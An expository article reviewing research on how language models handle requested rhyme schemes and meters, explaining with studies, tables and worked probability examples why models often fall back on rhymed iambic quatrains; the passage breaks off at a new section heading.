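# Unusual rhyme schemes and meters in language models: instruction, habit and planning

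## What a request for an unusual verse form asks of a language model

People often ask large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, to write poems on a given subject, and sometimes in a given form, such as a sonnet, a limerick or stanzas that rhyme in a particular order. When the form is uncommon, the model often writes a more common one instead, typically rhymed four-line stanzas (quatrains) with a regular weak-strong beat. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) studied poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, and called this combination a "default" mode. The models sometimes used it even when the prompt ruled it out, as when GPT-4 answered a request for a limerick with five quatrains.

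The instructed form is the form that the prompt asks for, and the default form is the one a model writes when nobody specifies a form. A model could respond to a plain request for another form with the default form for more than one reason, so the cause is less obvious than it looks.

### From predicting text to following requests

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the main stage of training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge collection of text, most of it from the internet. This procedure has no separate step for choosing a rhyme scheme, so whatever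 determines how a line ends has to act through the probabilities of the tokens in that line.

Training of this kind gives a model habits. Its prior for a form is the probability it gives that form after training but before any instruction. *Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 paper on how next-word prediction shapes models, predicts that a model's success will depend on how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text, even in a task where chance should play no part. The probability of the input should also matter, but less. So a model should get a rare stanza wrong more often than a common one, mainly because the stanza itself is rare and less because few people ask for it.

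McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, draw a related distinction between information a model learned in training and information in the prompt. The two can conflict. In their Memo Trap task, for example, the prompt asks for a version of "Absence makes the heart grow" that ends in "heavy" instead of "fonder". A request for an unusual rhyme scheme creates the same sort of conflict, but with a familiar pattern instead of a familiar phrase.

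Researchers call a model that has had only this first stage of training a base model. It continues text instead of answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference by giving two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web text, including mentions of the governor of Florida and an executive order. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

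A base model that ignores the words "rhyme it ABBA" may have missed the request rather than failed to rhyme. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small base model, tended not to write a poem at all unless the prompt was marked as an exchange between a user and an assistant. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses a similar workaround, putting three sample questions and answers before the real one because base models do not reliably follow instructions given without examples. Comparing base and tuned models on verse therefore usually requires changing the prompt along with the model.

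Instruction tuning takes a model that continues text and trains it further to answer requests. Developers show the model many requests with suitable responses, and it learns to predict those responses token by token. In preference training, human or automated raters compare whole responses, and the training moves the model toward the kind they prefer and away from the other. Lambert treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as the central method of preference training. The scores in this method often come from a second model trained to predict the raters' choices. Rating whole responses could matter for poems, because a rater who prefers a smooth poem in the wrong scheme to a halting one in the right scheme would be teaching the model to ignore the request. Post-training includes instruction tuning, preference training and newer reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program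 can check.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cautions that instruction tuning helps a model follow prompts but also changes the character of its prose. It also notes that recent base models such as Llama may have been trained on the output of other language models. If so, such a model's tendency to write quatrains could come partly from chatbot verse in its training data.

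### Rhyme letters and meters

A rhyme scheme is the pattern of rhymes at the ends of a poem's lines. The Poetry Archive's *Rhyme Scheme* explains that each new rhyme sound gets the next letter of the alphabet, and an unrhymed line can get an x. In ABAB, lines 1 and 3 rhyme, and so do lines 2 and 4. In ABBA, the outer lines rhyme with each other, and so do the inner lines. In ABCB, which some guides write as ABXB, only lines 2 and 4 rhyme. All three have long histories in English. The Poetry Foundation gives Gray's "Elegy Written in a Country Churchyard" as an example of ABAB, Tennyson's "In Memoriam" of ABBA, and Coleridge's "The Rime of the Ancient Mariner" of ABCB.

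Suppose a poem begins like this:

> A lantern swung across the night,  
> And frost had settled on the stone,

Lines 1 and 2 end in "night" and "stone", which do not rhyme, so the scheme cannot be AABB. Line 3 must rhyme with "night" for ABAB, with "stone" for ABBA, and with neither for ABCB.

| Scheme | Line 3 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ABAB | The fields below were hard and white, | And I was walking home alone. |
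| ABBA | And I was walking home alone; | The fields below were hard and white. |
| ABCB | The fields below were hard and bare, | And I was walking home alone. |

All of these are correct quatrains. Swapping the last two lines of the ABAB version turns it into ABBA, and changing one word instead turns it into ABCB. The opening lines are identical in every case, so the model can determine which continuation is right only from the instruction.

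Meter is a regular pattern of stressed and unstressed syllables throughout a line. The repeating unit is called a foot. A line with three feet is a trimeter, one with four is a tetrameter, and one with five is a pentameter. In the sample words below, from Harvard University's *Guide to Prosody*, capitals mark the stresses.

| Meter | Foot | Sample word | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iambic | weak-strong | about | The RIVer RAN beNEATH the BRIDGE |
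| Trochaic | strong-weak | pattern | RIVers CARry BROken BRANCHes |
| Anapestic | weak-weak-strong | understand | And the RIVer went UNder the BRIDGE |
| Dactylic | strong-weak-weak | credible | UNder the BRIDGE and the WILlows |

The dactylic line ends with a trochee, as does the dactylic line from Longfellow in the University of Pennsylvania's *Rhythm and Meter in English Poetry*. This substitution is common. Real poems seldom keep a meter perfectly, and an iambic line that opens with a trochee is still iambic.

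The name of a verse form often specifies both a rhyme scheme and a meter. Harvard University's *Key to Poetic Forms* defines a limerick as five anapestic lines of three, three, two, two and three feet, rhyming AABBA, and the "In Memoriam" stanza as iambic tetrameter rhyming ABBA. A model that falls back on iambic ABAB quatrains gets every part of the limerick wrong, but only the order of the rhymes in the "In Memoriam" stanza.

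Text does not directly show rhyme or stress. "Stone" looks like "gone" but does not rhyme with it, and "night" rhymes with "kite" and "height" despite their different spellings. A word's stress can also change with its position in a line. Walsh and colleagues note that in "I cannot rest from travel: I will drink", from Tennyson's "Ulysses", the first "I" is weak and the second strong. A text-only model has to infer rhyme and stress from how people spell, arrange and discuss words.

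### Habit and instruction as odds

The contest between habit and instruction can be put as a small calculation. Take the stanza at the end of line 2 and consider only ABAB and ABCB. The model's training favors one over the other by some ratio, the prior odds. The instruction then counts as evidence, and its strength is a ratio too: how much more likely such an instruction is to come before an ABCB stanza than before an ABAB one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

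odds after the instruction = prior odds × strength of the instruction

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model favors ABAB over ABCB by 9 to 1, so ABCB starts at 10%. An instruction that multiplies the odds of ABCB by 20 raises them to 20 to 9, a probability of 20/29, or 69%. An instruction that multiplies them by only 4 raises them to 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or 31%. This triples the probability of ABCB, but the model still usually writes ABAB. The instruction must multiply the odds by 9 to make the two forms equally likely, and by 81 to bring ABCB to 90%.

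A clear instruction can count for as little as 4 to 1 partly because the labels in a model's training text don't always match the verse beside them. Harvard University's page gives ABXB as the usual scheme of the ballad stanza, though it notes many variations, and illustrates the stanza with Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal". Those four lines end in "seal", "fears", "feel" and "years", which is ABAB. A model trained on enough pages like this may learn to rely less on the label.

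The same result can also come from different causes. A habit of 45 to 1 against an instruction worth 20 to 1 gives ABCB a 31% chance, just as 9 to 1 against 4 to 1 does. Counting the wrong poems will not show whether the habit was strong or the instruction was weak. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the habit or the instruction, for instance by first measuring what the model writes with no form specified.

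This account is an idealization that has some support as a summary of a model's behavior, but it does not describe the machinery inside the model. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used the same rule, prior odds times evidence, to predict how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would respond to up to 128 examples in its prompt. Most of the examples were yes-or-no answers in the voice of a persona, such as a psychopath. As examples accumulated, the model's answers changed slowly, then abruptly, then leveled off. On held-out data, the predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98. However, the researchers did not test poems, and their rule handles two alternatives at a time, while a poet can choose from dozens of schemes. The rule also fits averages better than single responses, and the researchers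 leave open how a model carries out the updating.

If the rule carries over to verse, finished stanzas should also count as evidence, since they become part of the text that the model continues. An early ABCB stanza would make the next one more likely to be ABCB, and one slip into ABAB would make another more likely.

### Three explanations for the wrong form

The simplest explanation for a failure is that the common form outweighs the instruction. The instruction raises the odds of the requested form, but not enough. For example, a model asked for ABBA might end line 3 on "white" to rhyme with line 1, when it should rhyme with line 2. Such a model can rhyme, and a few examples of ABBA in the prompt should help it follow the scheme.

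Or the model may be unable to handle the sounds. It aims for a rhyme with "stone" and writes "gone", or finds no rhyme at all. These errors should follow no consistent pattern, and they should spoil ABAB nearly as often as ABBA. ABCB helps separate this problem from habit because its third line needs no rhyme. A model that fails to rhyme will get that line right by accident, so repeated third lines ending in "white" or "light" after a first line ending in "night" point to habit. Habit and poor rhyming ability can still occur together, since a model might learn "night" and "white" as a familiar pair without any general grasp of rhyme. Meter offers no equally clear test, because a model that can manage only an iambic beat will produce iambic lines whether or not it has registered the request for dactyls.

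The third explanation is that the model plans toward the instructed form but loses it while writing. Some planning does happen. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, represents candidate rhyme words before it begins the line that ends in them. In the ABBA case, the model's internal state at the end of line 2 would favor "alone", but the words of line 3 would then make "white" the natural way to finish. In a longer poem, the same weakness could produce opening stanzas in the instructed form and later ones in the default. A single stanza that went wrong this way would look the same as one written from habit, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal state before line 3 starts, or altering that state and seeing whether the rhyme changes.

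## What models write when asked for uncommon rhyme schemes or no rhyme

A large collection of poems can show how often a model writes in the wrong form and which form it uses instead, though a finished poem doesn't always show why. Walsh and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 2,880 poems each, on about 40 subjects. Each model wrote 120 poems in each of 23 forms or styles, from haiku to prose poem, and 120 with no form specified. No prompt included a sample poem. For comparison, the researchers collected 3,692 human poems in the same 23 categories from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets.

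| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quatrains as a share of all stanzas | 66.8% | 59.6% | 16.7% |
| Poems containing a quatrain | 70.4% | 63.3% | 18.4% |
| Poems with at least one end rhyme | 90.2% | 89.5% | 65.0% |
| Average share of lines that rhyme | 63.9% | 65.2% | 29.5% |
| Mostly iambic poems, in a smaller sample read by hand | almost 74% | about 53% | just under 40% |

The prompts called for some of those quatrains. Ballads, pantoums, quatrain poems and common measure (a hymn stanza) consist of quatrains, and villanelles and many sonnets contain them. But these six forms make up only a quarter of the requests, while 63% to 70% of the models' poems had a quatrain. In the human collection, the same forms account for about a third of the entries, yet only 18% of all entries have a quatrain.

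The rhyme figures are less informative about unusual schemes. The program that counted rhymes accepted AA, ABAB, ABBA and ABCB alike, so a poem in the wrong scheme scored as well as one in the right one. The figures do show that the models rhymed without being asked. Every pastoral and every aubade (a poem about dawn) had at least one end rhyme, though neither kind of poem requires any.

The share of iambic poems fell from almost 74% to about 53% between the two models, based on 144 hand-read poems per model, six in each category. Walsh and colleagues don't think the default form changed. They suggest that GPT-4 was better at avoiding iambic meter when the prompt named a form without a regular beat, such as haiku or free verse. That is plausible, but only six of the poems per model came from prompts that specified no form, which is too few to show whether the default had weakened.

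GPT-4 was also better at keeping to a set length. Apart from outliers, all its sonnets had 14 lines, while GPT-3.5's ran to as many as 55. Limericks were the exception for both models, with a median length of 25 lines instead of five. The models typically wrote several proper limericks in a row, unlike the limerick that became five AABB quatrains. Walsh and colleagues take this to mean that the models could write the form but didn't stop after one. Another possibility is that the models also have a default length. The median poem had 36 lines when no form was specified, so a 25-line string of limericks keeps the requested stanza form while its total length moves toward that default.

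### Requests for verse without rhyme

A model that rhymes when asked for unrhymed verse can clearly find rhymes, so the mistake comes from habit rather than inability. The third line of an ABCB stanza allows the same test, but unrhymed verse extends it over a whole poem.

Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, asked ChatGPT for unrhymed verse in a series of conversations about breakfast. Davis first requested 20 lines in the style of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, which is in blank verse (unrhymed iambic pentameter). ChatGPT wrote 28 lines of rhymed couplets. Davis pointed out the mistake and asked for blank verse by name, three times in all, and got couplets every time. In another conversation, ChatGPT correctly quoted the unrhymed opening of Longfellow's "Evangeline" and then wrote three imitations of it, all in couplets, although Davis had said before the second and third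 that the lines should not rhyme.

In *Cultural Collapse* (2025), Heuser tested nine models, including two versions of ChatGPT, and found that only the ChatGPT models reliably left out rhyme when asked for blank verse. Davis's conclusion that ChatGPT was completely unable to write blank verse may therefore be too strong. The earlier conversation could explain the difference. Heuser just asked for "a poem in blank verse", but by the time Davis first used the words "blank verse", the text that ChatGPT was continuing already contained 28 rhymed lines. Each failed attempt added more, so Davis's four failures are closer to one persistent failure than to four separate ones.

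Heuser's study is much larger, with 15,018 poems from 22 prompts. Some prompts asked for rhyme, some asked for a poem without it, and some did not mention it. A program classed a poem as rhyming if at least 40% of its lines rhymed exactly. On human poems that editors had already labeled, 88% of the poems the program classed as rhyming did rhyme, and it identified 90% of the poems that rhymed.

When the prompt did not mention rhyme, the models rhymed 95% of the time on average. That exceeds any period in Heuser's historical sample, where the figure stayed between 84% and 91% for three centuries before falling to 4% among postwar poets. When the prompt called for unrhymed verse, the average was still 53%. The models differed widely:

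| Model or family | Poems that rhymed when the prompt called for no rhyme |
|---|---|
| Gemini Pro (Google) | 88% |
| OLMo2 (Allen Institute for AI) | 83% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 50% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 36% |
| DeepSeek | 31% |
| Llama (Meta) | 25% |

Heuser calls this persistence "formal stuckness". Some of the 53% may reflect misunderstanding rather than disobedience. Five of the eight prompts in this group explicitly ruled out rhyme, as in "Write a poem that does NOT rhyme". The other three asked for free verse, blank verse or the style of Walt Whitman, and a model could fail those because it didn't know what the label implied. Heuser suspects this happened with blank verse. ChatGPT got blank verse right but rhymed more than some other models when imitating Whitman. So the effect of an instruction seems to depend on its wording and on the model, even when every model has much the same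 habit of rhyming.

A prompt that forbids rhyme also contains the word "rhyme", which could itself encourage rhyming. To check for this, Heuser gave models the first five lines of 5,823 historical poems and asked them to finish each one, from memory if they knew it and otherwise in the same style. These prompts did not mention rhyme. After Heuser removed completions that seemed to come from memory, the models rhymed less on modern poems than on older ones, but still significantly more than postwar poets do. The gap was largest for Claude and smallest for ChatGPT.

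Heuser argues that the amount of rhymed English verse in the training text does not explain the models' habit of rhyming, and attributes part of the habit to instruction tuning. Poems that appeared in the models' training data, or that the models could recite, were not noticeably more likely to rhyme than other poems from the same literary collections. But this comparison only tests whether the training data favors rhymed poems within those collections, which are already full of rhymed verse and leave out song lyrics, greeting cards and amateur poems on the web. A model could learn to expect rhyme from all of that even if its training data did not favor the rhymed poems in the collections.

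Next-word prediction does not always lead to constant rhyming. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), researchers spent seven months teaching a model to write Hebrew poetry through prompts alone. It wrote coherent free verse, but they could not get it to rhyme or keep a meter consistently. They think next-word prediction rules out the planning that rhyme requires. But models that also predict the next word rhyme too much in English. Hebrew spelling usually leaves out most vowels, which may make rhymes harder to learn from text.

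### Requests for a particular scheme

Davis also asked for specific rhyme schemes, with mixed results. In one conversation, Davis used a poem by A. A. Milne that rhymes AABC DDBC, so that the last two lines of one stanza rhyme with the last two of the next. ChatGPT accepted Davis's explanation of the scheme but wrote four stanzas of AABB. Later, Davis asked for ABAB, with lines of alternating length. ChatGPT wrote AABB. Davis corrected it twice, and each time it wrote AABB again while describing the new version as ABAB.

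ABAB is a common scheme, so these failures don't fit a simple division between common and uncommon forms. ChatGPT habitually wrote couplets in these conversations, and ABAB was a departure from that habit. A study that assumes every model falls back on ABAB could mistake a couplet habit for random error.

ChatGPT's successes also suggest that rarity alone is a poor guide to which schemes a model will get wrong. It got the rhymes right on the first try for AABCCB and for a 12-line scheme built from two such stanzas. It also wrote a correct villanelle, a 19-line form with two rhyme sounds and two repeated lines. All of these are rarer than ABAB. AABCCB may be easier for a model with a couplet habit because it contains two couplets, with only lines 3 and 6 left to match. In Milne's scheme, lines 3 and 4 have no rhyme until the next stanza. The villanelle may be easier because its name usually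 appears near detailed rules and correct examples. With a single subject and so few poems, these explanations are only guesses.

*DIY LLM Evaluation, a Case Study of Rhyming in ABBA Schema*, a blog post by Dimmendaal for the consultancy Xebia, reports an informal test of several models from 2023 and 2024. Dimmendaal asked each model for a four-line ABBA poem on each of 45 topics. Claude 3 Opus followed the scheme 64% of the time, and GPT-4, the next best, 25%. With so few poems, each figure could be off by 13 or 14 percentage points, but the gap between the two is still clear.

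Two pairs of rhymes can be arranged in four lines in three ways: AABB, ABAB and ABBA. A model that always produced two pairs but ordered them at random would therefore write ABBA a third of the time, and GPT-4 did no better. The instruction may still have had an effect, because GPT-4's rate without it might have been close to zero. The test did not measure that rate for either model, so the effect of the instruction on both remains unknown.

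In one of Dimmendaal's sample errors, the model correctly copied the requested labels, A, B, B and A, but its lines end in "bloom", "flight", "gloom" and "right", which is the more common ABAB. Another poem ended all four lines on the same sound: "grind", "twined", "bind" and "resigned". Dimmendaal suggests that the familiar AABB pattern may outweigh the instruction, or that the model may start a line without a suitable ending in mind and get stuck. The ABAB poem fits the first explanation better, since it has two good pairs of rhymes and no sign of a failed search for one. Either explanation could fit the poem with one rhyme sound. Three models, including GPT-4, passed 95% when they had to choose each end word before writing its line, so a lack of rhymes was not the main obstacle.

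In *POEMetric*, Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026) tested newer models more systematically. For each of 203 human poems in seven fixed forms, they asked 30 models to write a matching poem, specifying the form, meter, rhyme scheme and theme. Some of the weaker models kept to one pattern for each form. For example, they wrote ballads in ABAB when asked for ABCB.

Poor rhyming does not easily explain this error, since ABAB needs one more rhyme than ABCB. The word "ballad" in the prompt may have contributed, since poets have written ballads in both schemes. If so, the name of the form favored the habitual ABAB even though the letters specified ABCB. Li and colleagues do not report how often the substitution happened, so it is evidence of the habit but does not show how strong it is. Models sometimes make a similar mistake when they read verse. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme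 Recognition* (2026) describes a ballad stanza that a model mistook for two couplets.

Even strong models made many errors in *POEMetric*. Li and colleagues wrote a program that passes a poem if its meter and rhyme each match the requested pattern at least 70% of the time. Of the seven models they examined most closely, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with half its poems passing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came next at 47%. These figures don't show how often a model chose the wrong rhyme scheme, because a poem with perfect rhymes could fail on meter. They are also weak evidence about rare forms, because 166 of the 203 prompts were for ballads or sonnets.

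The standard was also strict. The researchers used the same kind of check to filter 1,309 human poems for a regular pattern, and about 16% passed. But published poets often bend a form on purpose, while the models had explicit instructions to follow it.

The published outline does not specify how the program compares two rhyme schemes. If it compares them letter by letter, a single ABAB quatrain matches ABCB in three of four places, or 75%, and passes. The program could then count the substitution that Li and colleagues noticed as a success.

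### Larger and newer models

Within a family of models, those with more parameters generally did better on *POEMetric*. This is the best evidence that larger models follow verse instructions more closely, but it is indirect. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the scores behind the trend by rating every poem from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The main comparison averages form with creativity, imagery and overall quality, so a model could rank higher by writing better images while still getting the form wrong.

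Li and colleagues report the same trend for a narrower score that combines only form and theme. This score is more useful because, for models like the seven main ones, differences in it mostly reflect form. Almost every poem by those seven stuck to its theme, and their theme scores ran from 4.91 to 4.99, while their form scores ran from 2.29 to 4.26.

Size matters less in comparisons between model families, where differences in training can cancel the gains from a larger model. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had the lowest form score of the seven models, at 2.29, while Gemma 3, with 27 billion, scored 3.41.

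Extra reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-4o and GPT-4 ranked above OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, which write out long reasoning before they answer and so could, in principle, plan the rhymes. These rankings again combine form with quality. On form alone, Gemini scored the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 3.14 and GPT-4o at 3.70, while human experts scored both at 3.50.

Gemini judged its own poems along with the rest, but simple favoritism is unlikely to explain its first place on form. Li and colleagues had seven experts, including poets and professors, rate a sample of 58 poems, and the experts also put Gemini first on form, at 4.10, ahead of Claude at 3.88. The rule-based program gave the same order. Gemini's individual scores are less reliable, since its ratings across all the questions correlated with the experts' at only 0.38.

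In a far larger study of more recent models, *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected over 1.1 million poems in 15 forms from 16 models, most released in 2025. The study shows how many rhymes these models have available and how few they tend to use, but it does not measure whether the poems followed the requested form.

Each model produced between 9,817 and 20,077 different pairs of rhyming words, counting only rhymes no more than two lines apart. The most common 1% of those pairs made up 31% to 50% of all the rhymes, counting each pair once per poem. The figure was 12% in a collection of 1,442 human poems, though Matthews and Hamilton warn that this collection is much smaller and has a different mix of forms and subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems.

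Larger models rhymed more words and made more distinct rhyming pairs, with correlations to size of roughly 0.75. The share of its vocabulary that a model rhymed had no clear relation to size, so small models have fewer rhymes mainly because they use fewer words. None of the 16 models had so few rhymes that it would have to abandon ABBA.

A model's habit of reusing a few rhyme pairs could still cause errors in an unusual scheme. After a line ending in "night", for example, a model may end a line soon afterward with "light", even where the scheme doesn't call for that rhyme. This is plausible, but Matthews and Hamilton did not test it, and their main count leaves out the outer rhyme of ABBA, whose lines are three apart.

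The newest models in any of these studies date from 2025. The failures Davis and Dimmendaal reported came from an earlier generation, and some of the models in Heuser's study, such as GPT-3.5, are older still. *POEMetric* suggests that stronger models had improved by 2025 but were still unreliable. It gives no separate figure for ABCB, so it doesn't show whether the best of them still wrote ABAB when asked for ABCB.

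### Wrong from the start, or drift

In most of the clear examples, the poem had the wrong form from the beginning. The failed limerick that Walsh and colleagues quote opens with an AABB quatrain. ChatGPT's first attempt at *Paradise Lost* rhymes "begin" with "sin" in its first two lines. Dimmendaal's poems, at four lines each, are too short to show whether models start in the instructed form and drift away from it later.

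Heuser writes that models "gradually drift back" to rhyme after an instruction to avoid it, but the reported rates are for whole poems and don't show where in a poem the rhyming starts. For example, if the first ten lines of a 20-line poem don't rhyme and the last ten are couplets, half its lines rhyme. That is above the cutoff of four in ten, so it counts as a rhyming poem, just like one that rhymes from the first line.

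Heuser's completion test comes closer. A human poet wrote the first five lines, so when a model finished an unrhymed modern poem in rhyme, the form changed partway through. But the model had not written the opening, and the only instruction about form was to imitate the original's style. The test shows that a few lines of unrhymed verse are often not enough to stop a model from rhyming. It doesn't show whether a model would drift out of an instructed form after writing several stanzas in it.

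The long strings of limericks suggest the opposite. Walsh and colleagues quote the start of one by GPT-4 that kept to AABBA for 25 lines, or five stanzas. Each correct stanza may have made the next one easier, as we would expect if a model uses its own earlier lines as evidence of the form.

Long poems can also go wrong without any drift, because they offer more chances for a mistake. Suppose a model gets each stanza right 90% of the time, and a mistake in one stanza doesn't affect the next. It will get all ten stanzas of a poem right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), even though it is no more likely to fail at the end than at the start. To get all ten right 90% of the time, it would need to get each stanza right about 99% of the time.

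Now suppose that the model again has a 90% chance of holding the form from one stanza to the next, but never returns to it after writing a stanza in the default form. This is pure drift. The chance of ten correct stanzas is still 35%, but the poems with slips look quite different.

| | Slips are independent | A slip is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Stanza 1 is correct | 90% | 90% |
| Stanza 5 is correct | 90% | 59% |
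| Stanza 10 is correct | 90% | 35% |
| All ten are correct | 35% | 35% |
| At least seven are correct | 99% | 48% |

These two models would get the same score if a study counted only fully correct poems. If it passed any poem with at least seven correct stanzas, the first model would pass almost every time and the second would fail about half the time. *POEMetric*'s 70% threshold similarly makes a poem with scattered mistakes more likely to pass than one with a lasting change of form. Telling the two patterns apart requires a separate score for each stanza position, which none of these studies reports.

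## Meter, and how to tell habit from inability

Meter restricts every syllable of a line, whereas rhyme restricts only the last word. In the iambic line "The river ran beneath the bridge", seven syllables come before the last word and the seventh is weak, so one strong syllable completes the line. "Bridge" therefore fits, but "cathedral" would not. A person can count syllables on their fingers or listen for the beat, but a language model has to work out the count and the stresses from tokens, which show neither.

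If a model writes iambs when asked for trochees, the cause could therefore be habit or inability. Telling these apart requires evidence about what information models have about sound and what kinds of mistakes they make.

### What tokens hide

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, mostly according to which strings of letters are frequent, and passes the model a number for each one. The numbers for "night" and "kite" don't indicate that the words rhyme. The splits also ignore syllables. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) give the example of "musical", which has the syllables mu-si-cal but which a tokenizer might split into "mus" and "ical". They measure the mismatch as the fraction of gaps between letters where only one of the two divisions has a break. "Musical" has six gaps and the divisions disagree at three, so its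 score is 0.5.

Liao and Shi tested how much six language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, had learned about sound. They trained probes, simple statistical models that try to predict a property from a language model's internal state. In one test, probes had to distinguish 200 rhyming pairs from 200 pairs that don't rhyme. The words in each rhyming pair had different three-letter endings, so the probes couldn't rely on matching spelling. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best probe was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Putting slashes between the letters, which forced the model to process each letter separately, raised accuracy to 85%. On GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, the slashes raised it from 66% to 79%.

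Syllables followed a similar pattern. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct explained about 94% of the variation in syllable counts for words whose tokens matched their syllables, but about 79% for words with a mismatch above 0.25. Liao and Shi caution that most of their analysis is correlational. The mismatched words also have more relatives in other languages, for instance, so something other than the mismatch might make them harder. None of the probes tested stress, which matters most for English meter.

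A successful probe shows that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. When Liao and Shi asked models directly whether two words rhymed, the slashes no longer reliably helped. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out pronunciations in a phonetic alphabet, using 4,200 examples, 1,200 of them about sound. The model got better at judging rhymes, giving pronunciations and counting syllables. This suggests that some apparent inability comes from not applying knowledge the model already has, though the training may also have taught it new pronunciations.

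### Counting syllables and lines

The simplest way to test meter is to count syllables and ignore stress. In a 2024 conference paper, *Zero-Shot Metrical Poetry Generation with Open Language Models*, Agirrezabal and Gonçalo Oliveira asked two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 (2023) for four-line poems with 8, 10 or 13 syllables per line.

| Syllables requested | Lines correct, 7 billion parameters | Lines correct, 70 billion | Average error, 7 billion | Average error, 70 billion |
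|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21% | 26% | 1.4 syllables | 1.5 syllables |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 2.0 syllables | 1.7 syllables |
| 13 | 0% | 1% | 5.0 syllables | 4.3 syllables |

The larger model did slightly better. Lines of 13 syllables are rare in English verse, so habit could explain the errors, but these lines are also longer, which gives a model more chances to miscount.

The size of the errors is more informative. A model that aimed for 13 syllables and miscounted should land near 13, sometimes above and sometimes below. The smaller model missed by five on average. Agirrezabal and Gonçalo Oliveira don't report whether the lines were too long or too short, but 18-syllable lines are unlikely, so the smaller model's lines were probably too short, averaging about eight syllables. A model that ignored the requested number and always wrote lines of about eight syllables would make similar errors.

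Their test of line counts better separates rarity from difficulty. The larger model complied 89% of the time when asked for eight lines, but 21% of the time when asked for seven. Counting to seven can't be harder than counting to eight, but eight lines make two quatrains, while seven don't divide evenly into any common stanza. The average error implies that every poem that missed the seven-line target was off by exactly one line, and most of them probably had eight.

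Rarity doesn't explain everything, though. The larger model wrote 14 lines on request only 33% of the time, even though 14 lines is the length of a sonnet. Perhaps the number was a weak cue without the word "sonnet". Both models were also compressed, which may have lowered their scores.

The haiku is the best-known English form that depends on syllable counts, with lines of five, seven and five. In *TrochAIc*, a 2025 paper on the meter of AI verse, Glaser argues that models can now write 5-7-5 consistently but could not reliably write a 6-8-6 version, because the internet is full of 5-7-5 examples but not 6-8-6 ones. Glaser gives no figures, but the claim fits with *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), which reports that models trained on regular 5-7-5 haiku in Japanese tended to memorize patterns from the training poems instead of learning the general constraint.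 Even 5-7-5 isn't reliable enough for every purpose. *HaikuS2S* (2026) describes a system that replies to speech in haiku and uses an added syllable counter to make the model try again until the count is right.

### Stress

English meter depends on the number of syllables and where the stresses fall. Glaser compared GPT-4o's iambic pentameter with more than 100,000 lines by eighteenth-century poets, using a scansion program to mark the stresses in each line.

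The human lines often depart from the textbook definition of the meter. About 30% of the eighteenth-century blank verse lines contain the pattern strong-weak-weak-strong, which critics call a trochaic inversion. An example is "MAD in purSUIT", which opens a line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 129. When Glaser asked GPT-4o for verse with a trochaic inversion, the pattern was rarer than when the prompt didn't mention it. Three weak syllables in a row appear in 41% of the eighteenth-century lines and in only 5% of GPT-4o's blank verse.

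Glaser suggests that the models lack awareness of sound, and that prompts and fine-tuning pull anything to do with meter toward one or two rhythms. A lack of awareness alone should make lines irregular, but these are more regular than the human ones, which favors the second explanation. A request that mentions trochees may mainly signal "metrical poetry", which GPT-4o writes in strict iambs. But a model could also produce very regular iambs by stringing together familiar poetic phrases, without being able to control where the stresses fall, so the excess regularity is good evidence of a habit but only weak evidence that the model can control meter.

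In a small experiment, Glaser trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on 1,000 pairs of consecutive lines from *Paradise Lost*. The trained model kept to ten syllables and paused at varied points in the line, as Milton does. Without this training, the model kept pausing after the fourth syllable when told that it was Milton and should write blank verse. The model could therefore learn a more varied rhythm from examples, although the instruction had not produced one. However, Glaser shows only one passage from each version of the model.

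Glaser also mentions that Claude excels at the trochaic tetrameter of Longfellow's *The Song of Hiawatha*, an 1855 bestseller, but again gives no figures. If the remark is right, at least one model can sustain a meter that isn't iambic, provided there is a famous enough poem to copy.

Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *ByGPT5*, ran a broader test with much smaller models. They trained each model on quatrains labeled by rhyme scheme and meter, then asked for iambs, trochees, anapests and dactyls. The models followed the requested meter less often in English than in German. Belouadi and Eger point to the training data, in which over 80% of the English meters were iambic, compared with only about 60% of the German ones. This comparison comes closest to an experiment that varies the strength of the habit, although the German test used a different set of meters, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

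Access to spelling helped models with rhyme more than with meter. ByGPT5, which reads text in units no larger than a letter, outscored GPT-2 on rhyme by 5% to 20%, but all the models tested did about equally well on meter.

### Recognizing a form without being able to write it

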